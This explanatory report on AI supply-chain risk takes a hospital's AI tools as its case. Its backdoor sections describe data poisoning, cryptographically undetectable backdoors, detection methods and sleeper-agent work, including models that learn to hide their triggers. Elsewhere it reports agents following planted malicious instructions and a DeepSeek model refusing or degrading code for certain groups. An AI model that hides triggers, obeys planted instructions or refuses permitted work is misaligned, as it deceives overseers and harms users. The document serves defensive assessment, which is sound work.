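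Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found that traits sometimes passed between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and designs, although Cloud and colleagues' failure to transfer traits between unrelated models had suggested that teacher and student must share a base model. The effect was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training text both differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. An effect as small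 as the one Tang and colleagues measured would be easy to miss, so the two results may not conflict. A shared base model seems to make transfer much stronger but does not seem to be necessary.

A list of parent models is therefore an incomplete record of lineage. If the summariser's producer fine-tuned it on practice notes written by another model (the teacher), the record should also include the teacher and its base. Inspection can't replace this entry, because a trait passed on through the notes may not be visible in them, and comparing weights can miss a model's teacher. If someone later found a backdoor in the teacher, models trained on its output would also have to be re-examined, starting with those that share its base.

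### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models, no test can be guaranteed to find a backdoor if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans.

Honest training would give the bank a classifier *h* that labels each loan application +1 or −1. A dishonest firm instead delivers another classifier, *h̃*, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can slightly alter any application *x* to get an *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). For example, changing the last few digits of the loan amount might turn a refusal into an approval. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient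 if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The definition has a weaker and a stronger version, depending on what the bank can see. The weaker, *black-box* undetectability, applies when the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add such a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. The altered classifier checks for a valid signature hidden in the fine details of the input, which only someone with the key can produce. If the signatures are secure, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the altered and original classifiers differ. No practical test that only tries inputs can therefore detect the backdoor, though inspecting the weights might.

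Tampering is *white-box* undetectable if no efficient method can find it, even when the bank has the weights, the design and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to tamper undetectably in this sense with two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers from which training starts. The proofs rest on mathematical problems believed to be hard, which involve lattices and finding a hidden cluster in a random graph. If those problems are hard, no efficient method, existing or future, can detect the tampering, including searches of a model's internals for statistical outliers.

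The theorem is little evidence of how likely a backdoor is in the hospital's summariser. It covers classifiers with two possible answers, and the white-box constructions are for models far simpler than a language model. It also assumes that the attacker controls the training run, which an outsider who posts documents on the web does not. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

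Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes that more precise for backdoors that an attacker plants purely through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples installs the trigger rule, then the training procedure has learned the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, planting the rule and reconstructing it either both succeeded or both failed. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and the hospital wouldn't have any until something went wrong. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

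The theorem matters most when the producer is dishonest. In that case, no inspection of the finished model can always rule out a backdoor, so someone would have to verify the training, including the random numbers used. Backdoors from poisoned data can, at least in principle, be detected.

### What each check needs and returns

| Check | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| File scan | the model file | a warning about code that would run when the file opens |
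| Behavioural test | prompts | answers to compare with good ones |
| Inspection of activations | the weights and a set of prompts, often with a clean model for comparison | a score for each prompt |
| Trigger reconstruction | the weights | a list of likely triggers |
| Retraining | the weights and clean data | a changed model, with no verdict on the old one |

The hospital can do all of these for its summariser, but it can run only behavioural tests on the four tools that call a hosted model.

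### Scanning the file

Some model files can harm a computer without the model producing any output. Files in *pickle*, a common Python format for storing models, can contain instructions that the computer carries out as soon as it opens the file. Scanners look for such instructions but miss some. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that the scanner ModelScan wrongly passed nine malicious models, and that the scanner ModelTracer missed 40 of 84 (47.6%). Neither flagged any harmless models.

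Loading tools that run only the operations needed to read the weights blocked every malicious model in the comparison, though a strict loader can also reject a harmless file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends formats that can't contain executable code and says they rarely have significant downsides. These formats seem the better option for the hospital, because they keep out malicious code without anyone having to recognise it. But neither a safe format nor a file scan protects against a backdoor in the weights.

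### Why a clean test says less about a trigger

Behavioural testing is good at catching ordinary faults. Suppose the summariser drops an allergy from one note in a hundred. If staff test it on 300 of the hospital's notes, chosen at random, the chance that all 300 come out right is about 5%. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the fault is rarer than one in a hundred.

Now suppose that the model drops allergies only when a note contains a phrase that an attacker chose. If none of the hospital's notes contains the phrase, the test comes out clean whether or not the backdoor exists, even with 30,000 notes instead of 300. An ordinary fault rare enough to escape the test will harm few patients, but an attacker who knows the phrase can put it into as many notes as they can reach.

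Hu and colleagues' poisoned models showed little sign of tampering when the trigger was absent. After pretraining, the largest averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. The finished agents never issued the attacker's command on ordinary command-line tasks, and they did so in at most 0.06% of samples on other prompts without the trigger.

Behavioural tests work better in some cases. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) notes that poisoning that makes a model generally willing to do harm can show up in standard safety tests. A trigger may also be something that occurs in normal work, such as a file path or a topic. The hospital's own notes have some chance of containing that trigger, so testing on them could reveal the tampering, while a public benchmark probably wouldn't.

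### Looking inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a large set of numbers called *activations*. A trigger that changes the output has to change some of these, so a detector can look for unusual ones. Studies usually report the chance that a detector gives a prompt with the trigger a higher anomaly score than a clean one, and guessing would give 50%. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the detectors exceeded 94% on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. Those that rely on activations did worse on a complex trigger that depended on context. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes (simple classifiers that read activations) that scored above 99% on models with deliberately planted backdoors.

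These detectors mostly help while the model is in use, because they can only catch a backdoor when its trigger appears in an input. They also have to run on every input. If the hospital summarised 2,000 notes a day and set its detector to flag 1% of clean ones, staff would have to investigate 20 false alarms a day, even though the model probably has no backdoor.

Being able to detect a trigger doesn't necessarily make it possible to switch off the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched languages after a known trigger. It found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the response.

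In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) propose a way to search a model for hidden behaviour before use without knowing the trigger. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. Then they give both models a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ. The copy cannot learn the hidden behaviour from harmless prompts, so the activations should differ most on prompts near the trigger.

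The method scored 0.88 and 0.91 for two backdoored models, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random ranking would have scored 0.31. For a model with a fixed string as its trigger, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, and this may have made the task easier. The method only ranks prompts, so some will come top even for a clean model, and a person still has to decide whether they look sinister.

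### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger. The scanner first prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It then tests pieces of those fragments and scores them on signs that Microsoft found in backdoored models. A trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output unusually predictable. Parts of a trigger often work as well as the whole, which makes the search easier. The scanner returns a ranked list of candidate triggers, which staff could try on the summariser.

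*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) whose backdoors produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own, so the scanner's first step, which relies on such signs, may not always be effective. Microsoft describes the scanner as one of several defences.

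Other detection methods work well until an attacker tries to evade them. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. The same method failed on models trained to hide the trigger from it, though traces remained in the weights. Detection methods also need to be tested on clean models. In an initial trial, a scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly labelled all three tampered models "backdoored" but labelled all five clean ones "suspicious", so a hospital using it could not have approved any of the eight.

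### Retraining

The hospital could also skip detection and fine-tune the summariser on clean data to try to remove any backdoor, which sometimes weakens it. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. But in Hu and colleagues' largest model, the success rate with the natural trigger was 92.0% after the first stage of further clean training and 92.7% after the last. In 2024, Anthropic researchers studying "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors, found that safety training could leave the backdoor in place, and that training against bad behaviour could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

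More targeted methods have had some success at removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that disturbs the model's activations during training and improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But the hospital couldn't tell whether it had worked, because a model behaves the same with or without a backdoor until the trigger appears. After retraining, the staff would also have to check that the summariser still handled ordinary notes correctly.

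## Jurisdiction: which governments can reach a supplier

Inspection is worst at finding tampering by a model's own producer. Even an honest producer is subject to governments, one of which might order it to change a model, hand over customers' data or stop serving some customers. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over a firm. Most suppliers fall under the jurisdiction of several states: the one where the firm is registered, those where its owners and machines are, and often those where its customers live.

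### Four channels

A state can affect an AI component in four ways: by accessing the data that passes through it, compelling a change to it, forcing its withdrawal, or influencing how the developer trains the model. How many of these the state can use depends largely on where the component runs.

| Component | Access to data | Compelled change | Forced withdrawal | Influence on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
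| Hosted model | open | open | open | open |
| Downloaded open-weight model | closed if the user runs it on isolated machines | closed for the user's copy, open for later versions | closed for the user's copy, open for later versions | open until release, then fixed in the weights |
| Cloud service | open | open for software the cloud firm manages | open | does not apply |
| Chip | closed in normal use | open through drivers and firmware | open for new chips, repairs and updates | does not apply |

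The hospital group's letter-writing tool uses a hosted model, so every letter it drafts passes through the supplier's machines. A government with power over that supplier can demand the text, or order the supplier to change or withdraw the model. The summariser runs on the group's own machines. If those can't open outside connections, nobody abroad can read the notes, edit the weights or recall the file. A government could only have influenced the summariser earlier, through its training, and any effects would still be in the weights.

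A single tool can involve two governments in different ways. If the group ran a Chinese open-weight model on a server rented from a US cloud firm, Chinese officials would have no way to obtain the notes, but a US court could order the cloud firm to disclose what it stored. A rule that simply names DeepSeek treats the company's app, which sends users' text to its servers in China, the same as its weights, which send nothing when run on a hospital's own machines.

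### What governments can legally demand

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence services demand such help. Neither article mentions a court order or limits the duty to data stored in China. Article 8 requires the services to respect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations, but a firm that wanted to refuse a demand would have little chance of testing this protection in public. A customer who asks a Chinese supplier whether it has received a demand can't rely on the answer, because the supplier has a duty of secrecy.

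The Chinese government has a separate legal basis for influencing training. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but they also affect models used abroad when a developer releases the same weights there that it trained for the home market.

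Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider under US jurisdiction must produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it is stored. US investigators could therefore obtain the data of a hospital in Lyon whose AI tools run in a Paris data centre, if a US firm controls that data. They would need legal process, which for the content of communications generally means a judge's warrant. In some cases, a provider can ask the court to set aside an order that conflicts with the law of a country that has an agreement with the US. Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, but said this had never happened.

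Courts can also reach a supplier's data through ordinary lawsuits. In May 2025 the US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for no retention, because there were no logs to keep. A no-retention clause would probably protect the hospital's data better than a promise about where the servers are.

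US power to compel a change is less certain. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone, then dropped the case while Apple was contesting it, so no higher court ruled on the question.

The US government can force a withdrawal mainly through export controls. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends a product, software or technology to a particular country, to a company on its Entity List or for a particular use. The rules extend to many chips made abroad with US technology, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. The department can also impose a licence requirement by letter. It did so in April 2025 for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The department has since tightened its rules on data centres that rent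 computing capacity to Chinese entities, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware. A US order can also take away a hosted model, as the directive that led Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models did in mid-2026.

European governments have comparable powers. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let a judicial authority in one member state order a provider that offers services in the EU to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever the data are stored. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. British ministers can issue a secret notice that requires a provider to be able to remove its own encryption. In February 2025, after press reports of such a notice, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users.

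European sanctions can also cut off a service when neither the supplier nor the customer is European. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended the company's accounts. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the accounts within days.

The powers are broadly similar in scope, but the checks on them differ. A US or European supplier can usually contest an order before an independent court, and several large suppliers publish how many orders they receive. Orders can be secret there too, since US courts can forbid a provider from telling the customer about them.

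### What tests of Chinese models have found

Legal power shows what a government could do, but the main public evidence of what is in the models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

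CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. On one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so filters on DeepSeek's servers can't have caused the difference.

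The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Later evaluations make it hard to blame all of these weaknesses on nationality. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Beijing company, also known as Zhipu. CAISI attacked the model with the best of 31 public hijacking methods, using four malicious tasks and three routes (emails, calendar entries and documents), and no attack succeeded. In a second test, in which software kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the US hosted models.

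Even that remaining gap combines the effect of a model's origin with the effect of how it was deployed. CAISI ran the Chinese weights on its own servers without added filters, but tested the US models as their suppliers offer them to the public, including any extra filters the supplier had configured. A buyer choosing between these products can use the comparison as it stands. Isolating the effect of Chinese origin would require testing US and Chinese open-weight models under the same conditions.

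The relative cost and ability of US and Chinese models have also shifted. In 2025 one US model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average. By May 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest US equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with costs from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included unpublished ones, which is a reason to trust its estimate more. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a steady gap, while CAISI shows a growing one.

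How far Chinese models lag behind US ones depends on the subject. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks and put it about four months behind US systems, according to The Straits Times (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network with no active defenders. It got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

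Such results matter to governments because anyone can download these models and use them to attack others. They have little bearing on whether a hospital that uses one to summarise text is at risk from it.

### Political triggers in DeepSeek's code

The strongest evidence so far that influence on training can affect unrelated work is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave the full DeepSeek-R1 model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 different versions of its standing instructions. One version might mention that the code was for a bank, another that the customer was in Taiwan, but these details did not change the task. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. A language model graded the security of the answers and was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 that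 a person had also graded.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no such mention, and in 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but in absolute terms it is about eight more flawed answers per hundred.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own because each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers. A gap that large between two independent sets of 250 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike tried 121 versions. Mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) and of Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code, which is more persuasive. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so the refusals came from the model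 and not from a filter around it.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It favors the explanation that training on the Chinese government's official line taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected its code, but says it lacks the information to be sure. Comparing versions of the same base model fine-tuned with and without the political training could settle the matter, but nobody outside DeepSeek has both.

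In the same tests, a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, often showed even stronger biases. DeepSeek made it by training a Llama model, from the US company Meta, on R1's answers. A buyer who went only by the base model would have listed it as American, and lineage tests that compare weights would also trace it to Llama.

The political slant is the easiest of these findings to trace to origin. Chinese rules require it, and CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The weak resistance to hijacking looks like an ordinary difference in quality, since GLM-5.2, which is subject to the same laws, did much better. The insecure code is probably an unintended side effect of a legal requirement. CAISI's benchmarks measured ability, security and slant, and were not designed to find backdoors.

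Companies and governments elsewhere can shape training too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares the CrowdStrike results with the behaviour of a US model. In July 2025 a US executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to train models to meet those standards.

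### Rules about origin

The broadest US attempt at an origin rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in draft in March, defines American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". The draft would also have banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, singled out this wording for criticism. Read literally, the ban could exclude a chip made in Taiwan or a library with a foreign maintainer.

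On 17 June GSA replaced the draft with a narrower one. According to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026), the new draft applies only where a language model processes government data, but its duties there are more detailed. It was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) reviewed it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

Rules aimed specifically at DeepSeek are further along. In February 2025, Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove the company's products, apps and web services from their systems. In the US, a Department of Homeland Security order bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

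On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees proposed going much further, by barring all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Healthcare counts as critical infrastructure in the US, so if the hospital group were American and its summariser were built on a Chinese base model, it might have to replace the model even though no Chinese firm could access it. Both chairmen are Republicans, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the House, so the proposal's prospects depend on the new majority.

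The European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. It would let the EU identify high-risk countries and suppliers and restrict their products in 18 critical sectors, including health. Mobile operators would have to remove such suppliers' equipment from their networks. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal. Because it covers information technology in general, it is less clear how it would apply to a downloaded model that comes from a listed country but has no supplier than to mobile network equipment.

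China applies origin rules to chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contain any. That November, Reuters reported that the authorities had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them.

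Suppliers also exclude customers by nationality. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in unsupported countries, such as China, to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those countries. Anthropic reasoned that such owners can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The hospital group should therefore check who owns its vendors as well as who owns the model's supplier. If the billing tool ran on Claude and a Chinese company bought a majority of the firm behind it, the hospital could lose the tool even if its own ownership hadn't changed.

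### How good a guide origin is

The argument for judging a component by its origin is that inspection can establish little, while a buyer can often look up a producer's nationality. A dishonest producer that controls training may be able to hide a backdoor that no efficient test finds, and a producer under Chinese law may have to keep a government order secret. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose chairmen made the November proposal, compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models are harder to remove, since anyone can adapt and rename them and build them into other products.

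A second worry is dependence on Chinese models. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that their wide adoption gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The House committees note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. But ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that President Xi endorsed openness in July 2026, and that Alibaba then announced Qwen 3.8 would be open after keeping Qwen 3.7 closed. If access were restricted, users who already have the weights would keep them and lose only later improvements.

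The committees' evidence of direct harm is weaker. They cite breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which an attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning the banks from using Chinese models would not have stopped that attacker.

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, criticizes the committees for being vague about the risk to firms that use the models. They warn of problems that ordinary evaluations might miss, but he replies that this is presumably true of any AI system, wherever its makers are. He notes that DoorDash, one of the companies the committees examined, treats its models' inputs and outputs as untrusted, checks files against their hashes and accepts only safe formats. These measures limit what a bad model can do, but none of them reveals influence on its training.

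An origin rule aimed at foreign suppliers also does not address what a government can do to domestic ones. US authorities have designated Anthropic, a US firm, as a supply-chain risk, and the US government issued the mid-2026 directive that cut off access to its models. A hospital that replaced a downloaded Chinese model with a hosted US one would gain a supplier with stronger legal protections, but it would also open three channels that had been closed and would no longer hold the model's weights. CrowdStrike could examine R1's behaviour without DeepSeek's filters only because DeepSeek had published its weights.

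A supplier's country of origin seems a good proxy for the risks of data access, compelled changes and withdrawal of service, because these depend on who has legal power over the firm running the service. It is reasonable to keep patient notes off a service that must secretly assist a foreign intelligence agency, even without proof that it has done so. For downloaded weights, origin matters only for influence during training and the supply of later versions. The evidence on those risks supports extra testing, and perhaps exclusion from the most sensitive uses, better than it supports a general ban. Rules that name a nationality also depend on an honest record of origin, which Composer 2 lacked at launch.

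If the summariser is built on a Chinese model, the hospital could adapt CrowdStrike's design into an inexpensive test. It could take a few hundred real notes and make copies that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a birthplace in Tibet or a mention of Falun Gong. A clinician who doesn't know which version is which could then count the allergies omitted from the summaries. A model from any country could fail a similar test with different details.

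## Supplier concentration and shared dependencies

A supplier's home country affects whether a component might become unavailable. The number of tools that rely on the component affects how much stops working if it does. *Supplier concentration* is the degree to which many users or functions depend on few suppliers. A *shared dependency* is a supplier or component on which several apparently separate products rely. The hospital group has both, because four of its five vendors call the same hosted model.

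### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, *H*, is the sum of the squares of suppliers' shares of business. It is 1 for a single supplier and 1/*n* for *n* equal suppliers. Its inverse, 1/*H*, is the *effective number of suppliers*, the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index. The index also equals the chance that two units of business picked at random go to the same supplier. Competition authorities multiply it by 10,000, and under US merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

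The hospital's purchasing department sees five tools from five vendors, each with a share of 0.2. The index is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, or five effective suppliers. When shares are counted by underlying model, one supplier has 0.8 and the X-ray vendor has 0.2. The index is then 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, or about 1.5 effective suppliers.

When two suppliers with shares *a* and *b* turn out to be the same supplier, the index rises by 2*ab*. The four vendors that use the same model form six pairs, and each pair adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, for a total rise of 0.48. Discovering a shared dependency always raises the index, so an index calculated from contracts is the lowest possible figure unless some vendors divide their work among several models.

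The result also depends on what the hospital counts. Including the summariser gives six tools on three models, with an index of 0.50 and two effective suppliers. If the hospital counted requests instead of tools, and the X-ray tool handled only 5% of them, the index would be about 0.91. These figures don't measure how much a delay matters. A delay in the message-sorting tool matters more than a delay in billing because it might hold up an urgent message.

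### Shares at each layer

The same calculation works for a whole market, but published shares count different things at different layers.

| Layer | Largest shares | What the share counts | Index | Effective suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 60% (early 2026) | computing power of AI chips | at least 0.36 | under 3 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, about 71% (third quarter of 2025) | revenue from making chips of all kinds for other firms | at least 0.50 | under 2 |
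| Cloud | AWS 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% (third quarter of 2026) | business spending on cloud infrastructure | about 0.14 | about 7 |
| Hosted language models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% (late 2025) | business spending on access to models | about 0.28 | about 3.5 |

The chip design figure is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, and the manufacturing figure comes from the market research firm TrendForce. The manufacturing figure understates AI's dependence on TSMC, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. A buyer who orders from several chip designers still depends on one manufacturer, much as the hospital depends on one model through four vendors.

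The cloud shares are Synergy Research Group figures, reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Oracle and Alibaba have 4% each, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has 3%, and many other firms have 2% or less each. The market was worth $168 billion in the quarter. According to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), that total covers rented infrastructure, platforms for building software and hosted private clouds, and about a third of it comes from AI-specific services. The market has become slightly less concentrated over the past year because AWS lost three percentage points and Google gained three.

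Seven effective suppliers is probably an overestimate. Synergy's list counts Anthropic, OpenAI and CoreWeave as separate cloud suppliers, but Anthropic and OpenAI run their models largely on other firms' clouds, and CoreWeave rents much of its capacity to Microsoft. The shares measure revenue, so they don't reflect these dependencies. They are also worldwide figures that include suppliers such as Alibaba, which a hospital in Leeds is unlikely to consider.

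The figures for hosted models come from *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Menlo Ventures, 2025), which is based on a survey of US companies. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so there is reason for caution about its figures. The report also put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023, so the lead in this market can change hands within two years, whereas TSMC's has lasted much longer.

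For model hubs and libraries, it is more useful to ask how much would stop if one failed than to compare shares of spending, because most downloads are free. A hub outage does no harm to a hospital that keeps its own copy of the weights, but it could block a system that fetches the weights again whenever a new copy of the model starts. Libraries also don't compete for shares as clouds do, since one system may use thousands at once. If the hospital's vendors all used LiteLLM, the library that attackers compromised twice in 2026, they would share that dependency even if each called a different model.

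### What to ask a vendor

The company that sells the letter-writing tool buys access to the model, perhaps through a cloud firm, and can often change the model or the cloud firm without renegotiating with the hospital. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre describe how such services hide the layers beneath them, so customers may not know how a model was built or how its maker updates it. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that banks, too, have to consider their dependence on a model's developer even when their contract is with another software supplier.

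The hospital could see the overlap if it put the same questions to all five vendors:

- Which model does the product call, in which version, and who developed it?
- Whose machines does the model run on, and in which region?
- What does the product switch to if the model is unavailable, and does the replacement share a developer, cloud or region with the original?
- Which other outside services must work for the product to work, such as login, network protection or payment?
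- Will the vendor tell the hospital before any of these answers change?

A hospital may already have some of the records it needs to identify shared suppliers. Under EU and UK data protection law, a vendor that handles patient data on the hospital's behalf needs the hospital's authorisation to pass the data to another company. The model's supplier should therefore appear in the list of subcontractors attached to each agreement. One hospital employee could compare the lists for repeated names. The lists usually omit services that never handle personal data.

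It is easy to forget to check whether a backup supplier depends on the same infrastructure as the main one. After a Google Cloud outage in October 2026, the head of a payments company asked in ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* how many banks know whether their main and backup suppliers use the same Google infrastructure.

### What failed together in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Supplier | Duration | Cause | Affected services |
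|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI | over 10 hours | a routine operating system update cut graphics processors off from the network | ChatGPT and products built on OpenAI's models |
| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud | over 7 hours | faulty data crashed the service that authorises requests, worldwide | Spotify, Discord, Snapchat, part of Cloudflare |
| 19–20 October 2025 | AWS, Northern Virginia | about 15 hours | two automated processes collided and left a database service without a network address | Snapchat, Signal, Perplexity, Lloyds Bank, the UK tax authority |
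| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare | about 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | a configuration file grew too large for the software that read it | ChatGPT, Claude, X |
| 20 October 2026 | Google Cloud, London | about 8 hours | a "power event" | Revolut, HSBC, Lloyds Bank, remote court hearings |

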